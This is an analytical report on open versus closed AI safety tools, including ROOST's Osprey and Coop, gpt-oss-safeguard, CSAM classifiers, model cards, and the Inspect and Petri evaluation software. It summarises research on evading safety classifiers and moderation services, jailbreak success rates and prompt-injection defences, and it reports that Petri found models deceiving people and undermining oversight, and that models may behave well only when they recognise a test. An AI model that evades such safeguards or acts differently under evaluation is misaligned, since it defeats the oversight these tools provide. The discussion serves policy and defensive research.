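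Qwen3Guard's accuracy was 91.0% on prompts from public collections and 33.8% on 145 new prompts that Young wrote. Young suspects that developers had trained their models on the public prompts, which would make the usual test scores too high. The new prompts may also have been harder, since many presented a harmful request as ordinary business or research. The sample is small, but its margin of error of about eight points can't explain a 57-point gap. One of IBM's models had a gap of only 6.5 points, so the problem varies among open classifiers.

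Young also found that two of the ten classifiers sometimes answered a harmful request instead of labelling it. An operator who installs one of these retrained language models therefore needs to keep its output from reaching users.

Gpt-oss-safeguard did better in other tests. In *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a rival system, the smaller version scored between about 0.79 and 0.98 out of 1 on eight collections of attacks, and did better than the ordinary model of the same size on all eight. But these collections were fixed, and Krueger is concerned about people who use the weights to search for new weaknesses.

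Closed services have weaknesses too. *Old Tricks, New Models* tested image-moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google with about 600,000 queries and found that simple changes to pictures can break them. The researchers didn't need to know how the services worked. They were also able to send that many queries, which suggests that limits on use don't always prevent the repeated attempts that Swire thought made secrecy weak.

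*OpenRT* (2026) tested 20 general-purpose models, not classifiers, and found open and closed ones about equally vulnerable. It concludes that secrecy provides no tangible protection against sophisticated attacks. The results don't fully support this, because the only two models with an average attack success rate below 30%, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were both closed. They do support the weaker conclusion that keeping a model closed isn't enough to make it secure.

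None of these studies tests how well the same classifier resists attacks when it is published and when it is kept private. Anderson wanted comparisons of programs that had split into an open and a closed version, and gpt-oss-safeguard and Safety Reasoner are close to such a pair. Having the same group attack both would provide much better evidence than comparing unrelated products.

### Whether scrutiny leads to repairs

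The case for openness also depends on developers fixing the flaws that outsiders find. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found that OpenAI's current moderation service resists most attacks better than its predecessor. Attackers have to change a hateful message more to get it through, which tends to make the text slightly worse. But OpenAI built the newer service on a more capable model, which could explain the improvement without outside criticism. The service is also closed, so it isn't an example of publishing weights.

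The best-documented repair is Anthropic's redesign of its constitutional classifiers after testers found ways past the first version. Anthropic did this without releasing the classifiers, so hostile testing doesn't always require publication, though it does require a company willing to invite testers and act on what they find. But Anderson found that many security vendors kept quiet about flaws until publicity forced them to act. One vendor spent its whole notice period arguing about which department was to blame.

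Open tools reduce this dependence on the vendor because anyone can test them and publish the results. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) presents a small open classifier for Russian and English and compares 35 classifiers under the same conditions. The paper reports that its own classifier is weaker on heavily disguised text, and anyone can download the weights and check. This information helps operators choose a classifier or add another safeguard, but it also helps attackers find weaknesses. Young's tests could help both sides in the same way. Neither study reports that a developer repaired a classifier because of its findings, so the long-term benefit that Mavroudis expects remains mostly a prediction.

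### Updates, other safeguards and opponents

The case for publishing a tool is stronger when its operators can update it quickly. A forum that uses gpt-oss-safeguard can change its policy at once, but it can't fix a weakness in the model as quickly, and OpenAI can't fix it for the forum. The owner of a closed service can distribute a fix faster, but can also change the tool without warning. François and colleagues count protection from unexpected updates as a benefit of open tools.

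The risk of publishing a tool also depends on whether its users have other safeguards. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested ways of preventing a chatbot from revealing hidden information. Every defence that relied on the chatbot itself eventually failed, the strongest after about 250 rounds of attack. A separate filter on the chatbot's answers prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. Recognising a leaked secret is probably easier than judging whether advice is dangerous, so a safety classifier is unlikely to do as well. Still, an independent second check limits the harm when attackers learn to get past the first. Publishing gpt-oss-safeguard may therefore put a small site with no other protection at greater risk than OpenAI.

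Likely attackers' skill can matter more than whether the tool is open. *EvoHarmBench* (2026) used three AI models to help attack a closed model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacks succeeded 73.0% of the time with a DeepSeek model and 39.9% with a smaller one from Alibaba. They succeeded only 12.3% of the time with GPT-5.5, mainly because GPT-5.5 refused or produced harmless text. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), attacks that adapted to the models' responses did far better than fixed ones, which succeeded at most 0.2% of the time.

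Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to give the most help to people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. A casual spammer may not know how to use a model's weights, and an intelligence agency may not need them. The greatest danger comes from groups in between, especially if a single successful attack could do great harm. A forum with human moderators can therefore publish its spam filter at little risk. The case for secrecy is much stronger if a filter is the main barrier between a capable group and instructions for a biological weapon, and would take weeks to repair.

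## Who gains from free tools, and whose rules they carry

Publishing a safety tool can help attackers, but many sites can't afford protection unless somebody gives it away. A forum with 5,000 members can receive the same scams, threats and abuse images as a social network with a billion, but it can't pay a team of engineers to build its defences.

François reports in *Launching ROOST* that Bluesky, a social network that competes with X, says it takes "hundreds of tools and millions of dollars" to match the protection on established networks. Many sites review content by hand or in spreadsheets. ROOST's *Meet Coop V.0* explains that commercial review software is too expensive for them, can't be customised or works only with a particular cloud provider.

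New laws make this gap more serious. British rules extend hash matching to more sites, including pornography services, and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) supplied evidence for them, according to the IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. ROOST warns that if governments tighten the rules without improving the tools, only established companies may be able to comply.

### The launch of ROOST

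ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) grew partly out of Discord's bad experience with a supplier. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* reports that in 2018 Twitter bought Smyte, a startup that scanned other companies' uploads for spam and abuse, and cut off its customers 30 minutes after announcing the purchase. Discord, a chat service, was one of those customers and had to build its own system. Its chief legal officer, Clint Smith, noticed that Snap and Reddit had already built the same things but kept them private. Safety engineers similarly complained that they had to rebuild the same tools at every company they joined.

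ROOST launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 with $28 million. Its founding partners included Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox, along with the Knight Foundation, other philanthropies and organisations connected to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The Manila Times (2025) reports that the money was for the first four years, or about $7 million a year. Meta, Reddit and Snap did not join, although ROOST's software now connects to a free hash-matching program from Meta.

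The large companies also benefit. Discord's *How ROOST is Advancing Online Safety*, written by ROOST's board chair, argues that threats can grow on poorly protected small sites and later reach larger ones. Discord has also adopted improvements that outsiders made to the software it gave away. Nolan suggests that OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard partly to compete with Anthropic, whose models have a reputation among business customers for stronger safeguards. These motives may influence which tools companies release, though they don't make the tools worse.

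### How Osprey and Coop work

Discord developed Osprey, a rules engine that checks events on a site against rules that staff have written. Whenever someone logs in, posts a message or changes a username, the site sends Osprey a record of the event. In an example from Miller and Ayu's *Osprey*, when someone logs in with a known spammer's email address, a rule labels the account "spammer" and has the site reject the login. Rules can also use a classifier's score, such as the likelihood that a link is spam.

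Osprey stores the results in a database that staff can search. Staff might notice many accounts suddenly changing their display names, look at what else those accounts did, and write a rule to catch the next group.

Five engineers spent months separating Osprey from Discord's internal systems. Discord now runs the same engine that it offers to everyone else, but it did not release its full set of rules, so new users have to work out what to look for. Publishing every rule would have saved other sites a lot of work, but spammers would also have learned what to avoid.

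Coop is a review console, the software moderators use to examine flagged content. It began as Cove, a startup's commercial product. ROOST bought the code in July 2025 with donors' money and rebuilt it so organisations could run it themselves.

When a user reports a post, the site sends it to Coop with information about the author. Coop collects scores from any classifiers the site has connected and compares them with the site's thresholds. It can act on clear cases automatically, and it queues the others for a moderator, who sees the post, the author's history and the scores, then chooses an action. Coop sends that decision back to the site, which deletes the post or suspends the account. Coop can also send reports to NCMEC.

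### Reported use and savings

Most of the published figures come from Chang's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey*, ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) and *Coop 1.0*, and Miller and Ayu's article. Kyodo is a messaging service with a small team.

| Service | Tool | Reported use | Reported cost or saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | Osprey | About 400 million events a day, checked against 2,288 rules | Not reported |
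| Bluesky | Osprey | Over 45 million events and 100,000 enforcement actions a day | About $70,000 a year less for data storage |
| Kyodo | Coop | About 5,600 cases in one week, with six reviewers | $260 a month to run |
| Unnamed service with tens of millions of users | Coop | Not reported | About 95% less a year for safety tools |

Bluesky's main gain may have been speed. Analysts who spotted a new scam used to need an engineer to add a rule. With Osprey they write rules themselves, and the number of new rules has risen from 13 a month to 22. By an early estimate, Bluesky also saves about 70% on storage, which used to cost roughly $100,000 a year. Even the old storage bill was small compared with the "millions of dollars" that Bluesky says a full set of protections costs.

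The 95% saving is much larger, but outsiders can't check it without knowing which service reported it. Other users include Matrix, an open messaging network that runs Osprey, and newsrooms, fan communities and nonprofits that run Coop. Some organisations use Coop without telling ROOST, according to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026), so the total number of users is unknown.

### What free software still costs

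Kyodo's $260 a month covers servers but not staff. Six full-time reviewers at $15 an hour would cost about $15,600 a month, 60 times as much. ROOST says that Coop is 60% cheaper than the alternatives. If so, those would have cost Kyodo about $650 a month, and the $390 saved would pay for 26 hours of one reviewer's time.

Installing the software also takes skill. Kyodo's team struggled at first because the documentation was incomplete, and ROOST's volunteers helped them find errors and reduce the storage the software needed. In *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*, Khan (2025) warns that small developers and nonprofits may lack the expertise to adapt free tools, and suggests training, grants or technical support. The company Musubi runs Coop for customers who can't host it themselves, which solves the technical problem but makes them depend on a supplier again.

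Reporting child abuse requires knowledge that software doesn't provide. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, NCMEC is reluctant to put best practices in writing, so new platform staff often have to learn from larger platforms or industry groups. ROOST arranged a working session between Kyodo and NCMEC for this reason, but doing the same for thousands of sites would be hard.

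Small teams can save time by reporting hash matches automatically, which also spares staff from looking at the images. But a US appeals court ruled in 2021 that the government needs a warrant to open a reported file if nobody at the company has viewed it. Automatic reporting may therefore slow down police investigations.

Coop reduces the strain on reviewers by letting them view images in greyscale, blur them and keep videos muted. These settings make each image less vivid but don't reduce the number of images. If Kyodo's six reviewers each worked 40 hours that week, they had about two and a half minutes per case.

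Somebody also has to maintain the code. Khan gives the example of log4j, a free component that only a few developers maintained, even though a serious flaw in it affected software around the world. More than 50 people have contributed to Coop, but ROOST says some advanced features depend on continued funding and a larger team. ROOST's launch funding was meant to last until early 2029.

If ROOST closed, its users would be better off than Smyte's customers were, because they would keep working copies of Osprey and Coop. But they would lose the people who fix security flaws, and they could lose Coop's free classifiers from Google and OpenAI, which run on those companies' computers. ROOST says that all of Kyodo's safety data stays within Kyodo's systems, but its diagram of the set-up shows OpenAI's moderation service checking content.

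### Whether users are safer

There appears to be no independent evidence that people became safer on sites that adopted these tools. ROOST or its partners wrote the case studies, which mostly count events, reviews and savings. Discord says open-source safety tools cover more than 360 million users, but many of those are presumably Discord's own users, whom Osprey already covered before its open release.

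Kyodo's results come closest to a measure of safety. Kyodo sent NCMEC 19 reports in under two weeks with Coop, and ROOST says the threats would otherwise have gone undetected. But Kyodo had already been sending reports by hand, and ROOST doesn't compare those 19 reports with an earlier period. Reports might also have increased with the old system because Kyodo was growing fast. ROOST put its total at over 150 million messages in June 2026 and over 700 million in November.

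Even large report totals can mislead. Amazon's 380,000 reports in the first half of 2025 contributed to news stories about a huge rise in AI-generated CSAM. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, points out that every report matched a known image and none involved AI-generated material.

Asking users what has happened to them avoids this problem, because their answers don't depend on what a company detects. Tech Policy Press reports that in a Canadian survey of nearly 1,300 teenagers who had experienced sexual victimisation online, 39% said it had happened on Snapchat, although large platforms promise to detect intimate images of minors. That figure partly reflects how many teenagers use Snapchat, and a single survey can't show how much abuse the company prevented. Surveying users before and after sites adopt Coop, and on similar sites that don't, would provide much better evidence. ROOST's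 new research will measure the accuracy of CSAM detectors, which is useful but won't show how much abuse they prevent.

### Whose definition of harm

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, worries that a company's tools can spread its values. In remarks that Nolan quotes, Thickstun warned that if the whole industry adopted OpenAI's standards, "we risk institutionalizing one particular perspective on safety". Thickstun also thinks that any company's standards reflect the limits of its models.

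ROOST replies in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* that gpt-oss-safeguard applies whatever policy its user writes, so nobody has to accept OpenAI's rules. ROOST doesn't write content rules for sites either. Its collection of open models also includes classifiers from Mistral, Roblox and Musubi, so a site that distrusts OpenAI's model can try another.

This is a good answer for Osprey and Coop, which let each site define harm, but a weaker one for a classifier, whose training affects how it interprets a policy. Suppose a forum for teenage wrestlers bans posts that encourage "unhealthy weight loss". Wrestlers often lose weight quickly to qualify for a lower weight class, and the policy doesn't specify whether advice to skip dinner before a weigh-in breaks the rule. The model has to decide based on its training, and OpenAI trained the tool behind it to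 match the labels of the company's own experts.

The forum could add a sentence that allows such advice, but only after someone noticed the disagreement. Writing every exception in advance would be hard, since these policies seem to work best at a few hundred words. OpenAI's published accuracy tests don't measure how much the training matters. A better test would give the model pairs of opposing policies, one close to OpenAI's rules and one far from them, and compare the errors. ROOST's chief technology officer, Vinay Rao, says the model handled different policies well in ROOST's own testing, but ROOST helped release it.

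Sites can also adopt OpenAI's views by using its policies unchanged. In March 2026 the company published a set of policies for protecting teenagers, which developers can paste into gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) lists six subjects:

- graphic violence
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviours
- dangerous activities and challenges
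- romantic or violent roleplay
- age-restricted goods and services

Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, an organisation that works on AI and children, advised on what to cover and how to handle difficult cases.

The right rule on some of these subjects depends on the country or the product. A 16-year-old can legally buy beer in Germany but not in the United States. An acting app might want teenagers to rehearse a love scene from *Romeo and Juliet*, which a strict rule on romantic roleplay could block. OpenAI calls the policies a "starting point", encourages developers to adapt and translate them, and says they don't include all of its internal rules.

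No published figures show how many developers change the rules that come with these tools, but many probably change little. People tend to keep default settings, and OpenAI says even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules. A company that can't write its own policy may also have trouble seeing what is wrong with someone else's. Kyodo, for example, connected Coop to OpenAI's general moderation service, which uses categories that OpenAI chose.

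Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media hopes the teen policies will create a "safety floor" across the industry. A shared minimum would help teenagers on sites with no policy, but it could also produce the uniformity that Thickstun fears. Companies can add rules with little risk, but if they remove one that OpenAI and a children's group endorsed, and a teenager is later harmed, they will have to explain why.

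Publishing the policies makes it easier for others to see what is missing. Everyone.ai has already added one on chatbots that encourage teenagers to rely on them too much or treat them as an exclusive companion. Companies that sell chatbots have a commercial reason to overlook that harm, so it matters that an outside group could add it. Thickstun's warning is fair for small sites that never edit the policies, but a closed service with fixed categories would give those sites even less choice.

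### Reuse by censors

A site can use the same software to remove spam or political criticism. One of Bluesky's Osprey rules labels a new account as a spammer if it comes from a "high-risk" country and uses a domain known for T-shirt spam. A government-controlled network could replace that domain with a banned newspaper's, and the rule would label people who shared its articles. Staff could then look up those accounts' IP addresses and other activity. A censor could also give gpt-oss-safeguard a policy that forbids criticism of the president.

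ROOST describes gpt-oss-safeguard as a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". That reassures a forum that fears losing its tools as Smyte's customers did, but it also means nobody can take the model away from a censor. Coop's records of decisions and its appeals process may protect users, but the operator can switch appeals off. In November 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which keeps a register of open technology for governments and UN agencies, added Coop after reviewing, among other things, whether its design does no harm. The review doesn't restrict what people do with their own copies.

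Defenders of open tools can reply that wealthy authoritarian governments already have censorship systems. Free software would make more difference to poorer governments and to small companies that have to obey them. But even these governments and companies could censor by giving an ordinary open-weight language model a list of forbidden opinions, so withholding a safety classifier would offer little protection. It would also deny the classifier to independent sites that want to moderate without sending their members' messages to a large company.

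There seem to be no public cases of a government using Osprey or Coop this way. But outsiders can't see what an organisation does with software on its own computers, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

### False assurance

Some experts told Nolan that free classifiers could give companies a false sense of security. A company might install one and then dismiss its moderators, or let children use a service it would otherwise have kept for adults. Suppose a filter catches 80% of harmful conversations. If the company expands because it trusts the filter, and harmful conversations increase more than fivefold, more of them will get through than before it installed the filter.

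Mavroudis replies in the same article that the classifiers are probably useful to small businesses that couldn't train their own. Many of them would otherwise have no filter, so an imperfect one is an improvement if it doesn't lead them to take greater risks. OpenAI advises developers to combine its teen policies with monitoring, user controls and other safeguards.

Because warnings only help people who read them, Coop has a place for a model card beside every outside classifier it connects to, even if the classifier's developer has left the card empty. Site staff who see an empty card at least realize that they don't know how well the tool works. Coop's status as a digital public good could instead create false confidence if parents or regulators take it as proof that a site catches abuse. The published standard covers matters such as licensing, documentation and privacy, not detection accuracy.

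Paid tools can create false confidence too, but their suppliers may help customers test them and choose thresholds. A small site with a free tool usually has to do this itself. Checking a random sample of posts would show how often the tool flags harmless ones. The sample would show little about missed abuse, because if one post in a thousand is harmful, a sample of 1,000 will contain only about one harmful post. The site could also test the tool on posts that its moderators have already removed, although those exclude the abuse that nobody noticed.

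## Which parts of a tool to release, and who favours what

Discord gave away the Osprey program but not its full set of rules. Other owners have released different parts of their tools, and some of these choices are much easier to reverse than others. François and colleagues compared 20 content filters and found only four whose developers had published the training data. Meta released just the weights of its Llama Guard 3 models, under its own licence. The Allen Institute for AI released the weights, training data and documentation of WildGuard, an English-language classifier, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

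### What an owner can take back

Anyone can download the source code of PDQ, Meta's perceptual hashing program, whereas sites need Microsoft's permission to use PhotoDNA. A small site can therefore install PDQ without applying for access, and researchers can measure how well it matches cropped images to the originals. But someone with an old abuse image can edit it at home, recompute the hash after each change and stop when it no longer matches the original. Meta can publish a better version of PDQ, but it can't recall the copies people already have.

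Published weights are just as permanent. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, hosts thousands of versions of advanced models with their safeguards removed. Hundreds of these are versions of gpt-oss, the general-purpose model that OpenAI retrained to make gpt-oss-safeguard. Publishing that classifier therefore gave little new to people looking for an unrestricted text generator. The greater risk was that attackers could practise evading the classifier in private.

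Training data can help explain a classifier's mistakes. Early versions of Perspective, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity, gave higher scores to comments containing words such as "Black", "Muslim" or "gay". François and colleagues attribute this to training data where these words often appeared in abuse. Outsiders can discover such a pattern from the scores alone, but if the data is released, as WildGuard's is, they can also count the relevant examples and add harmless ones. However, training data may contain private messages or dangerous requests, and attackers can use it to find kinds of request that the developers left out.

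Publishing lists of hashes, or file fingerprints, carries a different danger. Thorn keeps a list of hashes of AI models known to generate CSAM. If Thorn published it, any site that hosts models could block those files, but offenders could use the hashes to search for copies elsewhere. Publishing a list of image hashes would address one fear about government misuse by letting people check whether it included, say, a protest leaflet. It would also let offenders see which of their pictures the authorities already knew about. Deleting the list later would not help, because offenders would have saved it.

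Policies and thresholds are easier to take back. When OpenAI published its policies for protecting teenagers, an outside group was able to add a missing rule on emotional dependence. The policies also show people how far they can go without breaking a rule, but OpenAI can rewrite them. A forum that uses Perspective could announce that it hides comments scoring above 0.8. Members could then check that it treats everyone alike, but a harasser with access to Perspective could reword an insult until it scored 0.79.

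Replacing a leaked watermark key protects only new content. If the key behind SynthID became public, Google could mark new pictures with a new key the next day. But the billions of items it has already marked would still carry the old signal, and a detector couldn't distinguish them from forgeries made with the leaked key.

| Part | Example | What publication gains | Main risk | Can the owner reverse it? |
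|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | PDQ | Anyone can install and examine it | Attackers can practise in private | No, but the owner can release a new version |
| Written policies | OpenAI's teen policies | Outsiders can find and fill gaps | People learn how to stay just within the rules | Yes, by rewriting them |
| Test results | OpenAI's CSAM classifier | Sites can set thresholds and plan reviews | Offenders learn where it is weak | No, though retraining makes the results outdated |
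| Weights | gpt-oss-safeguard | Sites can run and retrain it themselves | Attackers can make unlimited private attempts | No |
| Thresholds | Perspective | Users can check for equal treatment | Abusers can aim just below the limit | Yes, by changing them |
| Training data | WildGuard | Researchers can trace errors and rebuild the tool | Harmful or private material spreads | No |
| Hash lists | Thorn's list of models | Sites can block listed files | Offenders can use it as a search aid | No |
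| Keys | SynthID | Anyone can check content in private | Forgers can copy or remove the mark | Only for future content |

### How gated access works

To get access to a gated tool, an organisation applies and explains its purpose. If the owner approves, it issues an access code that identifies the customer in every request. The customer sends an image or message, and the service returns a label or a score. The owner can log the requests and cancel the code at any time.

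Suppose a criminal group sets up a front company, gets access to a spam classifier, and submits 3,000 versions of one message to find wording that the classifier accepts. The log would contain thousands of nearly identical messages with falling scores. If somebody checked the log, the owner could close the account and use the messages to retrain the classifier. However, the researchers who sent about 600,000 queries to commercial image-moderation services were able to complete their tests.

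An owner can withdraw access to a tool only while no one else has a copy. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that developers may one day restrict some models' weights to verified users with approved purposes. Vetting would reduce the number of people who could leak the weights, but restricting downloads is still much weaker than restricting access to a service the owner runs, because one leak would make the weights public permanently.

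Vetting can also exclude organisations that would use a tool responsibly. According to ROOST, hash matching came with little documentation and an opaque application process, and classifiers for new CSAM were often too expensive. OpenAI's classifier is free, but applicants must be able to report to NCMEC, a US organisation. A site in Kenya that reports to its own police might have to set up a second reporting system or go without the classifier. There appear to be no public figures on how many applicants suppliers reject or which countries those applicants come from.

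Even approved customers can't examine the tool properly. They can calculate precision by reviewing the flagged images, but to measure recall they would have to submit images they know to be abusive, which OpenAI forbids. They also can't inspect the weights to find out why the classifier made a mistake. The log that helps the tool's owner catch an attacker can also give the owner a record of what the customer's users uploaded.

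### What a model card can restore

A model card lets the owner publish test results while keeping the tool private. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and their colleagues proposed the format in 2019, and developers of general AI models now use it widely. Child-safety suppliers had much less commercial pressure to adopt it. Tech Policy Press counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM, so customers who wanted better documentation had few other suppliers to choose from.

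In the article, Mitchell and researchers from ROOST, Hugging Face and Cornell University say organisations routinely give up on child-safety tools because they can't evaluate or integrate them. They add that a lack of technical information has halted several child-safety programmes in the EU. A card gives a site some of the information it needs to choose a threshold and decide how many reviewers to hire. If the card shows low recall for one kind of image, the site can look for a second tool that handles it better.

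OpenAI's card for its CSAM classifier covers test scores, the design, the composition of the data and how the company chose the version it launched. Publishing the classifier's weaknesses may put pressure on the company to fix them. Rodriguez and colleagues say greater transparency led to less racial bias in other areas of image recognition.

Offenders can read the card too, but the Tech Policy Press article argues that attackers find weaknesses anyway, so a site should have several safeguards instead of relying on secrecy about one. This is a good answer if the card gives average results, because an offender who knows what share of images a classifier misses still can't tell whether it will miss a particular one. They could find out if they had the weights. The answer is weaker if the card describes exactly which edits defeat the classifier, especially if some sites have no other protection.

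Companies also have more self-interested reasons to hesitate, including fear of criticism and legal liability, which Rodriguez and colleagues mention. The first supplier to publish also has no competitors' figures to compare with its own, so a typical error rate may look unusually bad. If every supplier waits for another to go first, none publishes. OpenAI has now published first, which makes it easier for the others to do so but doesn't oblige them to.

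A card can't replace independent testing. OpenAI chose the images, the categories and which results to report. Outsiders can't repeat the test, try a new type of image or regroup the results by skin tone instead of American racial categories. If the test set lacked some kind of abuse, readers can't tell from the card how often the classifier misses it.

The Tech Policy Press article proposes closed evaluation servers to provide some of that missing scrutiny. A trusted organisation, such as NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation, would keep a secure collection of verified images. Developers would submit their classifiers, and the organisation would test them on the images and report the results by content type, demographic group and origin. Developers wouldn't need to see the images, and customers could compare rival products on the same test.

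The organisation running such a server would have to limit developers' attempts or publish every score, because a developer that submitted 50 versions and published only the best score would partly be reporting luck. NCMEC helped train OpenAI's classifier, so if it ran the server, it would have to use images that OpenAI hadn't trained on.

### Inspect, Petri and leaked test questions

Publishing the software used to evaluate AI models makes a test easier to check, but the results can become less reliable if the questions are public.

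Inspect is the evaluation toolkit of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. An Inspect test combines a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a scoring method. OECD's *Inspect*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools, notes that researchers can reuse parts of one test in another. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, the institute published Inspect in May 2024 and later released a guide to the methods it uses with the toolkit.

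Sharing the software helps because small differences in method can produce very different scores. A model that solves a task half the time on one attempt will solve it 87.5% of the time with three independent attempts (1 − 0.5³). Two laboratories could therefore report 50% and 87.5% for the same model without either making a mistake. If both publish their Inspect code and settings, someone else can rerun the tests and see why the scores differ. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform* quotes Ian Hogarth, then the institute's chair, who wanted "a shared, accessible approach to evaluations". OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) adds that independent researchers can review the software, which should make people trust the results more.

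Available tools can still be unreliable. François and colleagues cite 2023 research that found faulty or discredited methods in many of the tools then in the OECD catalogue. That research predates Inspect, but it is a reason to examine open evaluation software before relying on it.

Anthropic's Petri uses an AI agent to test how a model behaves in conversation. The agent starts from a short written scenario and tests whether the model will do something harmful or dishonest. *Petri* describes tests of 14 leading models with 111 scenarios, which produced examples of deception, attempts to undermine human oversight and cooperation with misuse. *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds 70 scenarios and mentions that the British institute has used the tool.

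Petri compares Anthropic's models with competitors' models, so Anthropic had a conflict of interest in running it. In 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that already hosted Inspect. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the purpose was to keep Petri independent of any single AI laboratory, so that companies and public bodies would see its findings as neutral. Because the code is public, outsiders can also check whether a new version is biased towards one company's models.

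Publishing the questions is riskier because developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident. Suppose a model can answer 60 of the 100 questions in a test. If it memorises the answers to a random 30, it will get those 30 right and about 42 of the other 70. Its score will rise to about 72 even though it has learned nothing else. Something similar may explain why Qwen3Guard did much better on public prompts than on the new ones Young wrote.

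Petri has less trouble with memorised answers because its agent generates a new conversation each time. But a model that has seen the published scenarios in training might recognise them and behave well only during tests. Anthropic warns that researchers can't see how a model behaves in general if it recognises that it is being evaluated. An add-on called Dish makes tests harder to recognise by running them with the model's real instructions and the software that surrounds it in ordinary use, but the model may still recognise a published scenario from its training.

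Evaluators can publish their software with some sample questions and keep the rest private. If a model does much better on the published questions than on private ones of similar difficulty, evaluators have reason to suspect that it was trained on the published ones. But outsiders can't judge whether the private questions are fair, so they have to trust the evaluator, much as users of a gated classifier have to trust its owner.

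Secrecy has another purpose for dangerous subjects, because a detailed test of whether a model can help make a virus may itself contain useful instructions. In October 2026 UK AISI announced tighter security for its tests of dangerous capabilities. That month it also released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow what an AI agent did during a test.

### Who favours open tools

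The best-known statement of support for openness in AI safety is Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* from October 2023, which calls openness "an antidote, not a poison". More than 1,800 people signed it, and few other documents on AI policy have attracted supporters from such different groups. The signatories included Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, as well as Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI.

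This is weak evidence that the signatories agree about safety tools. They mainly defend open models, and they acknowledge "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released". They come closest to discussing safety tools when they call for helping regulators adopt tools for monitoring large AI systems, but they don't say whether those tools should be public.

The statement did lead to work on tools. Surman and Bdeir write in *ROOST* that the response to it prompted Mozilla and Columbia University to start the Columbia Convening, a series of meetings on openness in AI. Mozilla also gave a small grant for the Columbia research that eventually became ROOST. The Convening's second meeting, in November 2024, brought together more than 45 people, and the contributors to its proceedings came from organisations including Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and AI Now.

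François and colleagues conclude in the proceedings of that meeting that openness can make AI safer by letting outsiders examine systems, more people fix problems and more cultures take part in oversight. They ask for filters that developers can adjust, better explanations of why a filter blocked something, and a practical guide to choosing and installing one. These requests are mostly about making tools easier to use, and they would remain reasonable even if some of the most sensitive tools stayed closed.

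The participants focused on accidental harm and misuse by people with little skill. They left out experienced, determined attackers, who are the main concern of people who want classifiers kept private. The proceedings therefore make a good case for giving ordinary developers better tools, but provide little evidence on whether to publish a filter that blocks instructions for biological weapons.

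Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) supports open models but takes no explicit position on open safety tools in its federal roadmap. Some of its proposals would help people who build such tools. It wants a national institute to offer startups and researchers evaluation tools and open-source software, and it wants government agencies to be free to buy open-source products. But it opposes rules that would make AI developers reveal model weights or trade secrets, so it would presumably also let the owner of a classifier decide whether to disclose its weights.

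The US government's clearest statement on the subject is the 2024 article its cybersecurity agency published under President Biden. The agency supported open security tools and expected AI to benefit from open tools that have both harmful and protective uses. Petropoulos and colleagues describe Washington as seeing strategic value in advanced open-weight models, but the Trump administration appears to have taken no position on whether safety tools should be open.

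Petropoulos and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, are more wary of open-weight models. They want stricter conditions for releasing more capable models and more investment in safeguards, but they don't discuss whether tools such as classifiers should be public. A public classifier wouldn't stop someone who downloads a model to cause harm, because that person can run the model without it. This may be why the think tank focuses on safeguards inside the model, such as removing dangerous knowledge from it. Critics say these methods weaken useful abilities or are too easy to get around.

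Views on open models are therefore a poor guide to views on open tools, and some organisations treat different tools differently:

| Organisation | Open general-purpose models | Open safety tools |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | Supports them | Supports them and helped fund the research behind ROOST |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Supports them | No explicit position |
| Trump administration | Sees strategic value in them | No known position |
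| Centre for Future Generations | Wants stricter conditions for more capable models | No stated position |
| Anthropic | Its chief executive called advanced open-source AI dangerous in 2023 | Published Petri but keeps its classifiers private |
| OpenAI | Has released some but keeps its leading models closed | Published gpt-oss-safeguard but restricts its CSAM classifier |

Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, sent a joint letter urging the White House and Congress to be very cautious about regulating the publication of open models. The letter's position is specific to models, so someone could agree with it and still want CSAM hash lists and watermark keys kept secret. Anthropic's choice to publish Petri but not its classifiers is also consistent, because Petri helps outsiders find faults in models, while publishing the classifiers could help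 people get around them.

Two groups that want stricter rules for advanced AI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Public Citizen, also appear to have no stated position on open safety tools. Both have called for mandatory audits of advanced AI. If those audits covered safeguards, an auditor could examine a classifier that the public can't download. This would provide independent scrutiny but wouldn't give small sites a tool they could use.
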